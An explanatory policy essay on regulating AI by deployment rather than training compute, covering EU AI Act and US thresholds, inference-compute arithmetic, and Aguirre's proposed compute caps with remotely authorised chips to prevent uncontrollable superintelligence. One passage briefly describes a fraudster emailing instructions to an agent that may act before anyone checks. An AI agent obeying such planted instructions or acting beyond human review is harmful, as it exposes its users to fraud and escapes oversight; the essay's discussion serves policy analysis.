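# Regulating AI systems by how they are deployed: thresholds based on running compute, users, data, access and supervision

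## Regulatory thresholds and why most use training compute

Governments that regulate advanced AI have to decide which companies and products their rules cover. Most set a numerical threshold and place extra duties on any company whose model exceeds it. The threshold has nearly always been based on training compute, the amount of computation used to produce the model. Deployment-based regulation instead uses triggers that depend on what happens after the model is built: how much computing power runs it, how many people use it, what customer data it handles, whether it can access the internet or physical machinery, and how long it works before a person checks it. Such triggers are common in other fields but still rare in AI law.

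### What a threshold does

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. One of its examples is the Dodd-Frank Act, under which a US bank with 250 billion dollars or more in total assets counts as systemically important and the Federal Reserve supervises it more closely. Thresholds can also exempt small organisations. For example, US businesses with less than 500,000 dollars in annual revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping duties under federal labour law.

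A threshold like this is crude because risk rises gradually while the legal duty begins all at once. A bank just under the line may be as fragile as one just over it. Total assets are also only a proxy for the damage that a bank's failure would do, which regulators cannot measure. Regulators accept these flaws because anyone can read total assets off a balance sheet.

### Training, inference, and the thing that gets deployed

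The usual proxy in AI law is training compute. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them by running data through the model repeatedly. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers. This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). The law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s would be the car's speed.

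*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the scale with the A100, an older Nvidia chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. The threshold in European law is 10^25 FLOP. Reaching it in a week would take about 53,000 of these chips at full speed, and more in practice because chips rarely run that fast.

Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs. A single request uses a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run, but requests to a popular product can add up to a substantial amount.

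People seldom use a bare model. The European Commission, in its published answers to questions about the EU's AI Act, treats a model as a component that needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. Heim and Koessler similarly distinguish the model, meaning its parameters and source code, from everything around it, though they warn that no common definition exists. A deployment is a system used in a particular setting, for particular people, with particular permissions. For example, a hospital and a games company could buy the same system, but only the hospital might connect it to patient records.

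These distinctions have legal consequences. For now, the European Commission counts all versions that a provider derives from the same large pre-training run (the long first phase of training, on broad data) as one model, whatever names the provider sells them under. The heaviest EU duties on the most advanced AI apply to the model defined this way, while a separate set of rules covers systems.

### Why lawmakers chose training compute

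Most thresholds use training compute in large part because developers can estimate it in advance. A company cannot book tens of thousands of chips for months without knowing roughly how much computation it will use, so the Commission expects providers to estimate their training compute before a large pre-training run starts. Duties can then begin before the model exists. A company that knows it will cross the threshold can arrange security and testing before training, and a regulator can learn of the model before the public does.

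Training a frontier model also takes specialised hardware and many millions of dollars, so a high compute threshold exempts universities, individual researchers and most start-ups. Evading the threshold is unattractive because, as Heim and Koessler point out, a developer who cuts compute for a given design and training method generally ends up with a weaker and therefore less worrying model. Cloud companies that rent out the chips could confirm how much compute a developer used without learning how the model works.

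Training compute is linked to risk through capability. Researchers have found relationships, known as scaling laws, in which a model's loss (the size of its prediction errors) falls predictably as training compute, data and parameters increase. Practical abilities also improve with compute, but less evenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, after which scores jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. Whether or not they are right, training compute is a fair guide to a model's general ability but does not reliably show whether it can do a particular dangerous thing.

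The remaining step is to infer risk from capability. More capable models can do more harm when malicious people use them or when the models pursue the wrong goals. Heim and Koessler add that people will probably use more capable models more widely and rely on them more, which makes failures more harmful. The case for training compute therefore includes a prediction about deployment.

### The rules in late 2026

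The EU's AI Act has the most developed scheme. The Commission's guidelines use 10^23 FLOP of training compute, together with the ability to generate language, images or video, as an indication that a model is general-purpose. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model matches the most advanced ones and classifies it as having systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model reaches the threshold or the provider knows that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

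A provider can challenge the presumption with evidence that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, though the duties apply in the meantime. Pointing to good safeguards generally does not help, because safeguards reduce a risk without showing that the model never posed it. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in that decision, and the number of users is another listed criterion. The Act therefore includes deployment factors, but the Commission weighs them case by case.

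These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems but, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, left the obligations on general-purpose models unchanged.

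Whether 10^25 is still the right number is disputed. Article 51 of the Act (ai-act-law.eu) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds by delegated act when technical progress makes that necessary, which it can do without reopening the law. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025), a reporter for the regulatory news service MLex, wrote that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision that would let companies rebut the classification. A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, judging by the headline of LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25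 FLOP within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. As far as public reporting shows, the threshold had not been amended by late 2026 and was still the figure negotiators agreed on in 2023.

The rise in the number of models above fixed thresholds was predictable. Heim and Koessler put the growth of training compute at about fourfold a year, or tenfold in roughly twenty months. At that rate, many models will exceed a fixed threshold two or three years after only a few leading models do.

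In the United States, the first such rule was President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. It required companies to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, to report how they protected the model's parameters, and to share the results of safety tests. It also required reports on the possession of large computing clusters, defined by how many operations they could perform per second. These clusters can run models as well as train them. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in 2025.

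State laws still use the 10^26 figure. California's first attempt, SB 1047, combined a compute threshold with a training cost threshold of 100 million dollars, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Its successor, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on developers whose revenue exceeds a set amount. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold and takes effect in January 2027.

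### What the number misses

Supporters of training compute concede that it is a rough measure. The Commission's guidelines call it an "imperfect proxy" but the most suitable one at present, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft.

One difficulty with training-compute thresholds is deciding which computation to count. EU law includes pre-training, fine-tuning (further training that adapts the model) and the generation of artificial training data, unless those data are publicly accessible. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the scaling laws describe pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total and added about 14% in the largest case they knew of, and that other companies fine-tune released models too often for anyone to keep remeasuring the total. But they also cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be equivalent to as much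 as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, which is in tension with leaving those improvements out. Neither method would capture an improvement equivalent to a fivefold increase if it added only 1% to the computation used.

A larger difficulty is that the same amount of training compute produces more capable models as algorithms improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research on language models in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. If that pace held, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP would take about 10^24 two and a half years later, and a model with it would fall well below the European threshold. This is a reason to lower the threshold over time. France and Germany want to raise it, and there is a respectable argument for that too. If models at the current threshold turn out to pose little risk,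 the rule burdens companies for nothing. Heim and Koessler conclude that it is not obvious whether the threshold should go up or down, which I think understates the problem for a rule whose main attraction is its simplicity.

Bommasani and colleagues add that models for text, images and other media need very different amounts of compute, so a single threshold cannot suit them all. Developers also now improve their models partly by using more compute at inference, which a measure of training compute leaves out, and they train small models on the outputs of large ones, which makes it hard to decide which compute to count toward which model. According to Heim and Koessler, Hooker argued in 2024 that training compute is a doubtful proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler accept some of the difficulties but object that she misdescribes what existing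 rules use training compute for.

### Four kinds of threshold and three tests

Training compute is one of many possible bases for a threshold. The California report groups them by whether they describe the developer, the cost of building the model, the model itself, or its impact on the world.

| Kind | Example for AI | Comparable rule elsewhere | When the figure is first known |
|---|---|---|---|
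| Developer | Number of employees | US businesses with at most 10 employees are exempt from some injury logs | At any time |
| Cost | Training compute | US plants need a permit above 100 or 250 tons of a regulated air pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant | Before training, as an estimate |
| Model | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | US children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | After training |
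| Impact | Number of commercial users | Stricter EU rules for online platforms start at 45 million monthly users | After release |

Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing thresholds to suit the purpose of the rule. A legislature that wants to protect start-ups can exempt companies with few staff. If it is worried about misuse, it should consider the model's capabilities, and if it is worried about disruption from mass adoption, it should consider the model's impact. The researchers advise against general measures of company size, because a small firm can build a very influential model (they cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek), while a huge firm in another industry may only be experimenting with AI.

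Purpose is not enough, though, because some quantities are useless in practice however relevant they are. The report proposes three tests.

A quantity's determination time is when it can first be known. A regulator cannot reasonably require a company to take care in choosing training data if the company learns only after release that the rule covers it. Training compute can be estimated before training starts, so it suits such a requirement better than user numbers, which are known only after release.

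Measurability concerns how hard a quantity is to measure and whether people agree on the method. Sources differ slightly on training compute. Bommasani and colleagues say that fairly authoritative methods for measuring it exist. Heim and Koessler say there is no standard method, but that the details hardly matter because training compute is growing fourfold a year. That is true of a model far above the threshold, but the details matter more to a company whose model is just below it.

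External verifiability is whether someone other than the regulated company can check the figure. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York to warn that when each company alone decides whether a law covers it, many may do nothing, and the law can fail unnoticed. Outsiders can repeat a capability test if they have access to the model, but to check training compute they need the cooperation of whoever runs the chips. Impact is even harder to check, because a developer that publishes its model for anyone to download may not know how many people use it.

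Applying these tests, the report concludes that training compute should never be the only criterion, and that evaluations and measures of impact are promising but not yet practical.

### One model, many deployments

Among the defects the California report lists is that training compute takes no account of how companies distribute a model or how the economy adopts it. Faster algorithms and synthetic data make training compute a worse measure of capability, and a regulator could respond by measuring capability more accurately. But even a perfect measure of a model's capability would not show where the model runs.

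A model's risks depend on how it is deployed, even when its training compute stays the same. Suppose a researcher runs a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP on a machine with no network connection, types in questions and shows the answers to an audience. A wrong answer would be embarrassing. A company then builds the same model into an agent (a system that uses tools to carry out tasks with many steps), gives it a browser, a mailbox and a payment account, and sells it to five million people. Now the same error can recur across millions of accounts, a fraudster can send the agent instructions by email, and the agent may act on its mistake before anyone reads it.

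Heim and Koessler reply that training compute was only meant to be a first filter. When a model crosses the threshold, regulators should learn about it, and the company should have to spend money on understanding its risks. Evaluations and risk assessments then determine which safeguards the model needs, and any initial precautions can be dropped if they prove unnecessary. Heim and Koessler think most requirements in a full system of AI law should not depend on training compute. They suggest combining it with the number of users so that the rules cover the most widely used models, but they reject user numbers as the first filter because nobody knows them before release.

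This is a good answer for models above the threshold. The model in the lecture hall gets a closer look, which can show that it needs little regulation. The answer works less well for models below the threshold, because the second stage can't correct mistakes about models that never reach it. A modest model inside a product with a hundred million users would be missed in this way. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models are dangerous and leave them partly to other regulation. In Europe, the Commission can designate such models individually, but only if it notices them. Better algorithms will put more capable models below the threshold each year.

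A training compute threshold filters models once, around the time of training. A model may go from demonstration to mass product long afterwards without any change in its training compute, so something else has to trigger a second review. Deployment figures are known only late, but this matters much less for a second review, because duties such as monitoring incidents or supervising an agent's actions cannot start before release.

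## How deployment compute is counted

Deployment compute is the computation used to run a model once it is in real use, whether for customers or inside the company that built it. It is an obvious candidate for a second regulatory trigger because regulators already measure training compute in the same unit, and the same chips can both train and run models. But "the compute a deployment uses" can mean any of four quantities, and a company may be very large by one measure and negligible by another.

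### Capacity, total, rate and effort per task

Compute capacity is how much computing a company's installed chips could do at full speed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts one H100 as performing 1,979 trillion operations per second in theory, so OpenAI's capacity was about 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s. A regulator can use this figure to judge how large a deployment could become at short notice. The figure does not show how the chips are being used, and OpenAI uses them for training and experiments as well as deployment.

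The total number of operations over a period, in FLOP, measures the actual scale of use. A rule based on this total has to specify the period, because any product that stays on the market long enough will pass any fixed total.

The rate is the number of operations per second that a model is using at a given moment. Dividing it by the rate one copy needs gives the number of copies running. That number matters most for agents, because ten thousand of them can work on separate tasks at once without any customers. Rates also vary with the time of day, so regulators would have to specify whether a rule applies to the average or the peak.

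Deployment compute can also be counted per task. Models often solve harder problems if they reason at greater length, or if they make many attempts and something selects the best one. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) describes a pattern from experiments in which each tenfold increase in this compute adds about the same number of percentage points to accuracy. Someone who uses a lot of compute on one problem may therefore get an answer that ordinary users of the same model never see.

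### From tokens to operations

The practical way to count operations is to count tokens, the words and word fragments in which a language model reads and writes, and then convert them. The usual approximation is:

FLOP per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

Running a model takes two operations, one multiplication and one addition, per active parameter for each input or output token. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, because it also involves working out how to adjust the parameters, which takes roughly twice as much computation as running the model. A model's deployment compute therefore exceeds its training compute once it has processed about three times as many tokens in use as in training.

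The calculation uses active parameters because many current models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many internal blocks. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. The model uses about 64 billion FLOP per token, and a calculation based on its total parameters would overstate that by a factor of 31.

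The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. At 64 billion FLOP per token, the formula implies that a prompt of 8,000 tokens takes about 0.7 milliseconds on the rack of 72 Nvidia chips in Epoch AI's example. Epoch AI's estimate, which includes attention, is about 1 millisecond. The rack runs attention at half speed because it uses a more precise number format for that step, so the extra 0.3 milliseconds corresponds to roughly a fifth more operations. That gap is tolerable, but attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. At 128,000 tokens, it would take sixteen times as much compute per token, which is more than everything the formula counts.

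A threshold for capacity would have to name a number format, because chips run faster when they use shorter, less precise numbers. The rack in the example can perform 720 quadrillion operations per second with 4-bit numbers but only about half as many with 8-bit ones, so the same hardware could fall on either side of a threshold that named no format. Some models also store their parameters as integers, and a rule that counted only operations on decimal numbers might miss part of their computation. Heim and Koessler avoid this problem by counting operations of any type.

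The formula also doesn't show how many chips a service needs, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. To write each new token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters and the record of the conversation from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Epoch AI fitted its estimates to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to share K2.6's design. It found that chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed when arithmetic was the bottleneck, and about 30% of their rated memory speed when memory was. At these rates, one rack writes about 400,000 tokens per second while reading eight times as many. The simple formula counts this reading and writing as 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about a third of the rack's theoretical maximum.

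Utilisation is a third for a rack with a steady queue of requests, and the average will be lower wherever demand drops at night. Utilisation also depends on the hardware. In SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview*, a set of benchmark results, one Nvidia chip running DeepSeek V4 Pro produced 255 tokens per second, while a competing AMD chip produced 91 at the same speed for each user. A regulator who inferred operations from a list of chips could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

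### A public service and a fleet of agents

Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters serves 100 million people, and each person uses 10,000 tokens a day, input and output combined, or about one fairly long request. The service processes 10^12 tokens a day at 2 × 10^11 FLOP each. That is 2 × 10^23 FLOP a day, or an average of 2.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. After 50 days it has used 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for training compute.

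This hypothetical service is small by industry standards. If its chips ran at a third of their theoretical peak speed, it would need about 3,500 H100s. Epoch AI reports that Google recently claimed to be processing 1.2 billion tokens per second across its products, about a hundred times as many as this service. One proposal would cap the rate of computation at 10^20 FLOP/s, which is 43 times what the service uses.

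Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents on the same model, each writing 50 tokens per second around the clock. Together they use 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 13% of what the public service uses, but they have hardly any users, so a threshold based on user numbers would not cover them.

The 13% covers only the agents' output, which is much smaller than their input. Epoch AI treats 25,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens as typical of agents that write software. Much of that input is repeated, so providers store the intermediate results of processing it and reuse them. In one estimate, Epoch AI assumes that stored results cover 80% of the input. The agents' share of compute depends heavily on how a rule counts this input.

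| Deployment | Tokens computed per second | FLOP/s | Compared with the public service | Days to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million people | 11.6 million | 2.3 × 10^18 | 100% | 50 |
| 30,000 agents, output only | 1.5 million | 3 × 10^17 | 13% | 386 |
| 30,000 agents, with the 20% of input not in store | 9 million | 1.8 × 10^18 | 78% | 64 |
| 30,000 agents, with all input recomputed | 39 million | 7.8 × 10^18 | 337% | 15 |

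The agents do the same work in every case, but the count for that work varies by a factor of 26. A real case suggests the higher figures are plausible. Epoch AI cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. That is about twice as many per day as the 100 million people in the example use, although stored input presumably made up a good part of Meta's total.

### Extra inference in place of training

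Thresholds for training compute are based on the assumption that a model's ability is largely fixed when training ends. Game-playing programs showed long ago that computation during use can replace some training. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue did most of its computation during play, examining more than a hundred million positions per second. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo used trained networks to suggest promising moves and examined far fewer positions, even though Go is a harder game. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues point out that its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was still much weaker when it played without searching ahead.

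In language models, too, extra compute at inference can substitute for training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports earlier Epoch AI research on this. On a mathematics benchmark, making ten times as many attempts improved performance by the same amount as using five times the training compute. On a coding benchmark, a thousandfold increase in inference improved performance more than a hundredfold increase in training. Pistillo and Villalobos regard this as a possible loophole, since a developer could train a model below the threshold and make up the difference by using more compute when the model runs. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) says that a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers once may need only 10^24 in one that reasons longer or tries repeatedly. These figures are illustrative rather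 than measured, but they are consistent with the coding result.

The exchange between training and inference compute has limits. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation that draws on the same research, estimates that a single technique can usually shift at most one to two orders of magnitude of compute between the two. Repeated attempts also help only if something can recognise the right one. Automatic tests can do this for code, but for many other tasks a second model has to score the answers. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds, in a simplified mathematical model of this case, that extra attempts beat extra training when the scoring is good and the task is easy enough, and that their advantage shrinks as tasks get harder. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) finds, in another simplified model, that training can make repeated attempts more productive, and that a developer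 with a fixed budget should then train for longer than a simple comparison of the two would suggest. If large language models behave in the same way, a developer who trains less will find it hardest to catch up on the most difficult tasks, which probably include many of the dangerous ones.

Available computing capacity also limits the exchange. If the hypothetical public service used a thousand times as much inference for every request, it would need 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Running at a third of their rated speed, all of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have delivered about half of that, so nobody could have offered such a service to 100 million people.

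A single user with one hard problem, however, could use a million times the compute of an ordinary request without adding much to the service's total. An ordinary request of 10,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^15 FLOP, and a million times that is 2 × 10^21, or 1% of what the service uses in a day. A threshold for total deployment compute would therefore miss this substitution when one user makes it, and catch it only at a scale where it takes too much compute to be practical. A limit on compute per task would fit the problem better, but a user can divide a task into thousands of requests, and the provider may not be able to tell that they belong together.

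Developers also use more compute in training to reduce the compute needed in deployment. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) added the compute for a model's expected use to the compute for training it and compared several families of models on the sum. The more use a developer expects, the stronger the case for training a smaller model for longer, though the extra training is worthwhile only if the model handles a very large number of requests. Suppose that the developer in the example could get the same quality from 50 billion active parameters by using another 10^25 FLOP in training. It would save 10^23 FLOP every day, which would offset the extra training compute in 100 days. A cap on only training compute or only deployment compute would push developers to use more of the other.

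### How developers divide their compute

Since developers rarely publish counts of operations, most estimates of the split between training and inference rely on spending. The newest figures come from the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed in October before selling shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent 8.95 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, of which at most 27% went to serving paying customers. A year earlier, that share was up to 44%. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude took up to another 7% in 2026, and that training, research and internal use took at least 66%.

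These categories follow accounting rules and do not match what a deployment threshold would count. When Anthropic's own staff run Claude to write software, they are deploying it, but the estimate groups that use with research. Deployment's true share could be well above a third, and outsiders cannot tell from the published figures how far above.

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and training and $2.7 billion on inference, while OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between the two, after leaning toward research in 2024. Older figures from companies with mass-market products show a higher share for inference. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite Google's report that inference took 60% of its machine-learning energy from 2019 to 2021, and Meta's figure of 65% for a language model in 2022. Energy and money are different measures, and neither converts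 neatly into operations. For example, Anthropic typically pays more per unit of compute when it has to buy at short notice.

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues also write that inference often uses far more compute than training for the most advanced language models. This and Anthropic's figures can both be true, because most research compute goes into experiments and other development work rather than training the released model. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. A company can therefore spend more on research than on serving customers while one of its models uses far more compute in deployment than it took to train. If the model in the worked example took 10^25 FLOP to train, serving its users would take the same amount of compute in 50 days.

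### Lower counts without lower risk

Suppose the provider in the example replaces its model with one that performs equally well with 20 billion active parameters. The daily total falls from 2 × 10^23 to 4 × 10^22 FLOP, and the service now takes 250 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. It still serves the same 100 million people, with as many mistakes and as many opportunities for misuse. If a threshold lay between the two daily totals, the provider would no longer be subject to the duties it triggers, although the risk had not changed.

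Developers constantly make improvements of this kind because they save money. Epoch AI finds that the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. The number of operations has probably fallen more slowly, because costs also reflect hardware prices. Still, the range is too wide for a legislature to write a sensible schedule of yearly reductions into law.

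Some improvements get more tokens out of each chip while leaving the operations per token almost unchanged. The Decoder reports Nvidia's claim that better software raised throughput 2.7-fold on the same hardware in about six months. If a provider used the extra throughput, its token total would rise, but its measured compute capacity would not change. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. A fixed limit on compute capacity would therefore allow about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

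Other techniques add operations. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which raises throughput by a factor of 1.6 to 2 in Epoch AI's example. The large model does some work on guesses it rejects. A count taken from the chips would include this work, but one based on the tokens customers receive would not.

Greater efficiency may not lower a company's total for long, because people use more of what becomes cheaper. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues compare this to coal in the nineteenth century, when more efficient use increased consumption. If people used the 20-billion-parameter model five times as much, the count would return to 2 × 10^23 FLOP a day. Epoch AI's rough indicators suggest demand for tokens is growing about tenfold per year. A fixed limit on total operations could therefore cover more companies every year while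 the services just below it became more capable.

A regulator could count tokens instead, and then switching to a smaller model would not change the count. But a token from a simple autocomplete program would count as much as one from the strongest model on the market.

### Timing, measurement and outside checks

Of the four quantities, capacity can be determined earliest. Companies order chips long before they need them (Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead), while totals and rates are certain only once the model is running. Capacity also limits the total. A company whose chips can perform 10^18 FLOP/s cannot exceed about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, so a regulator could know in advance which companies could cross a threshold and ignore the others. This limit is less reliable when companies can rent chips, because a company that runs short can add capacity quickly.

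Total operations are reasonably easy to measure. Providers that charge by the token already count tokens, and they know how many parameters their models use. But the law would have to specify how to count stored input, attention and rejected guesses, and the agent example shows that the treatment of stored input can change the total a lot.

Regulators would also have to decide which company's total includes the compute used when a cloud company runs another company's model. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models may need up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet. OpenAI's published figures probably exclude this use. Anthropic pays for the compute when its cloud partners run Claude, so its spending includes the same kind of use. Two companies with identical deployments could therefore report different totals, even if both reported honestly.

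Capacity is also the easiest of the four for outsiders to check. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's capacity in two ways, from the electrical power the company had disclosed and from reported spending. For the end of 2025, the two methods gave 1.74 and 1.64 million H100-equivalents. For the end of 2024, they gave 384,000 and 506,000. The 2024 estimates are far apart but still useful for deciding whether a company is anywhere near a threshold. However, OpenAI is unusual in having published its power use over several years. For Anthropic, Epoch AI had to rely mainly on an estimate in an OpenAI memo to investors, which may be biased because OpenAI is a competitor.

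Checking what the chips are used for is much harder. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers. Cloud companies know how many chips a customer rents, but they would need more verification methods to distinguish inference from training. No company knows the total compute used to run a model that anyone can download, because its users may be running it on thousands of machines with different owners.

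## Proposals to cap or require deployment compute

None of the laws described so far sets a maximum or minimum amount of compute that a company may use to run AI models. People who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, have proposed both. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, calls for a cap on how fast any AI system may compute while it is in use. *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, would instead require leading developers to use most of their compute to run models for customers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would let existing models run in any quantity, but mostly on chips that inspectors monitor.

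### Aguirre's speed limit

Aguirre thinks nobody could control a superintelligence, so governments should prevent anyone from building one. His chapter *How to not build AGI* proposes two hard limits. The total compute used to produce any AI output, including training, could not exceed 10^27 FLOP, which was more than any developer had used when he wrote. A system could not compute its outputs faster than 10^20 FLOP/s. He limits inference as well as training because the most capable systems need huge amounts of compute for both. He calls compute a very imperfect proxy for capability and risk, but one that people can measure and verify.

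Lighter duties would begin below the caps. Developers would report the compute of models that exceed 10^25 FLOP in total or 10^18 FLOP/s in operation. If a cluster with fast internal connections could exceed 10^18 FLOP/s, its chips would need regular authorization from a remote "governor" (by default, the company that sold them) to keep computing. Developers could avoid strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm without proof of fault, by staying below a threshold set at no more than a tenth of the caps.

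Aguirre would start with US rules and extend them through an agreement among the US, China and other countries that make advanced chips. A new international agency could then lower the caps if better algorithms made them too high, or raise them if that proved safe.

The number of chips the limits allow depends on the number format, which Aguirre does not specify. One of his footnotes equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s, a tenfold difference in speed per chip, but the comparison seems to mix formats. The H100 figure matches its 16-bit speed, while the B200 figure matches the 4-bit speed of the chips in the 72-chip rack described earlier. With 8-bit numbers, the chips in that rack are only about two and a half times as fast as H100s.

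| Limit | H100s, 16-bit | H100s, 8-bit | Newer Nvidia chips, 8-bit | Newer Nvidia chips, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP/s (stricter verification) | 1,010 | 505 | 200 | 100 |
| 10^20 FLOP/s (cap) | 101,000 | 50,500 | 20,000 | 10,000 |

Under these caps, the largest cluster that could legally run a model, at 10^20 FLOP/s, could also train one up to the legal limit of 10^27 operations in 116 days. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's chips could together compute at about 34 times the capped rate.

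The threshold for stricter verification is much easier to cross. Aguirre estimates that 100 B200s cost about 5 million dollars, which many companies and some universities could afford. A few large chip makers would build in the controls, but many more organisations would have to run their clusters under them. Aguirre calls the scheme minimally invasive because only a few large companies would face requirements, but this is true only of the chip makers.

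### One conversation or the whole cluster

A limit of 10^20 FLOP/s also needs a rule for deciding which computations belong together. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* contain four definitions for this purpose:

- The compute causal graph of an output is the set of all computations that could have changed the output if they had come out differently. It includes inference, training and the preparation of data.
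- Training Compute is all the computation in the causal graph of a trained network.
- Output Compute is all the computation in the causal graph of one output, including the Training Compute of every network involved.
- The Inference Compute Rate is the compute used to produce the next output, divided by the time between the two outputs.

If an AI model produced some of the inputs, the count also includes the computation used to produce them. The same rule applies to the inputs of that earlier computation, and so on back to the point where a person significantly changed an input. In doubtful cases, a computation counts unless there is a clear reason to think it had no effect.

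Under Aguirre's proposal, if a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, the small model's compute total includes the training of both. However, developers would need records of where their data came from, and Aguirre does not define a "significant" change. A developer could claim that light editing by its staff is significant, which would remove most of the compute from the total.

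Aguirre approximates the Inference Compute Rate of a network running at a steady rate as the total speed of the cluster that runs it. This approximation works if the whole cluster is working on one problem, but it fails badly for a public chatbot.

The previous section described a hypothetical service with 100 million users. If its model writes 50 tokens per second in one conversation, and each token takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP, the conversation uses 10^13 FLOP/s. Another user's question about tax law doesn't affect the answer in this conversation, so it lies outside the causal graph. The service's whole cluster of about 3,500 H100s could perform 6.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s at full speed.

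| What counts as the inference rate | FLOP/s | Share of the 10^20 cap |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 10^13 | 0.00001% |
| All conversations together, on average | 2.3 × 10^18 | 2.3% |
| The cluster at full speed | 6.9 × 10^18 | 6.9% |

The definition and the shortcut give figures for this service that differ by a factor of about 690,000. The service is legal under both, but a larger one might not be. Google claims to process about a hundred times as many tokens. If one cluster did all of that work with the model in the example, its capacity would be about seven times the cap, even though each conversation would still use one ten-millionth of what the cap allows. The shortcut could therefore ban a chatbot just because many people use it. This calculation does not show that Google would break the rule, because its products use many models of different sizes.

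The causal definition fits Aguirre's purpose better because it distinguishes a coordinated system from many unrelated users. If 30,000 agents divide up a project, read one another's results and combine their work, almost everything each agent computes could change the final output, so their computation counts together. Based on the previous section's figures, each agent uses between 10^13 and 2.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s, depending on how much of its input it has to recompute. A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would therefore allow between about 385,000 and 10 million of them to work together. The cap would affect only very large projects, even under the definition that suits it best.

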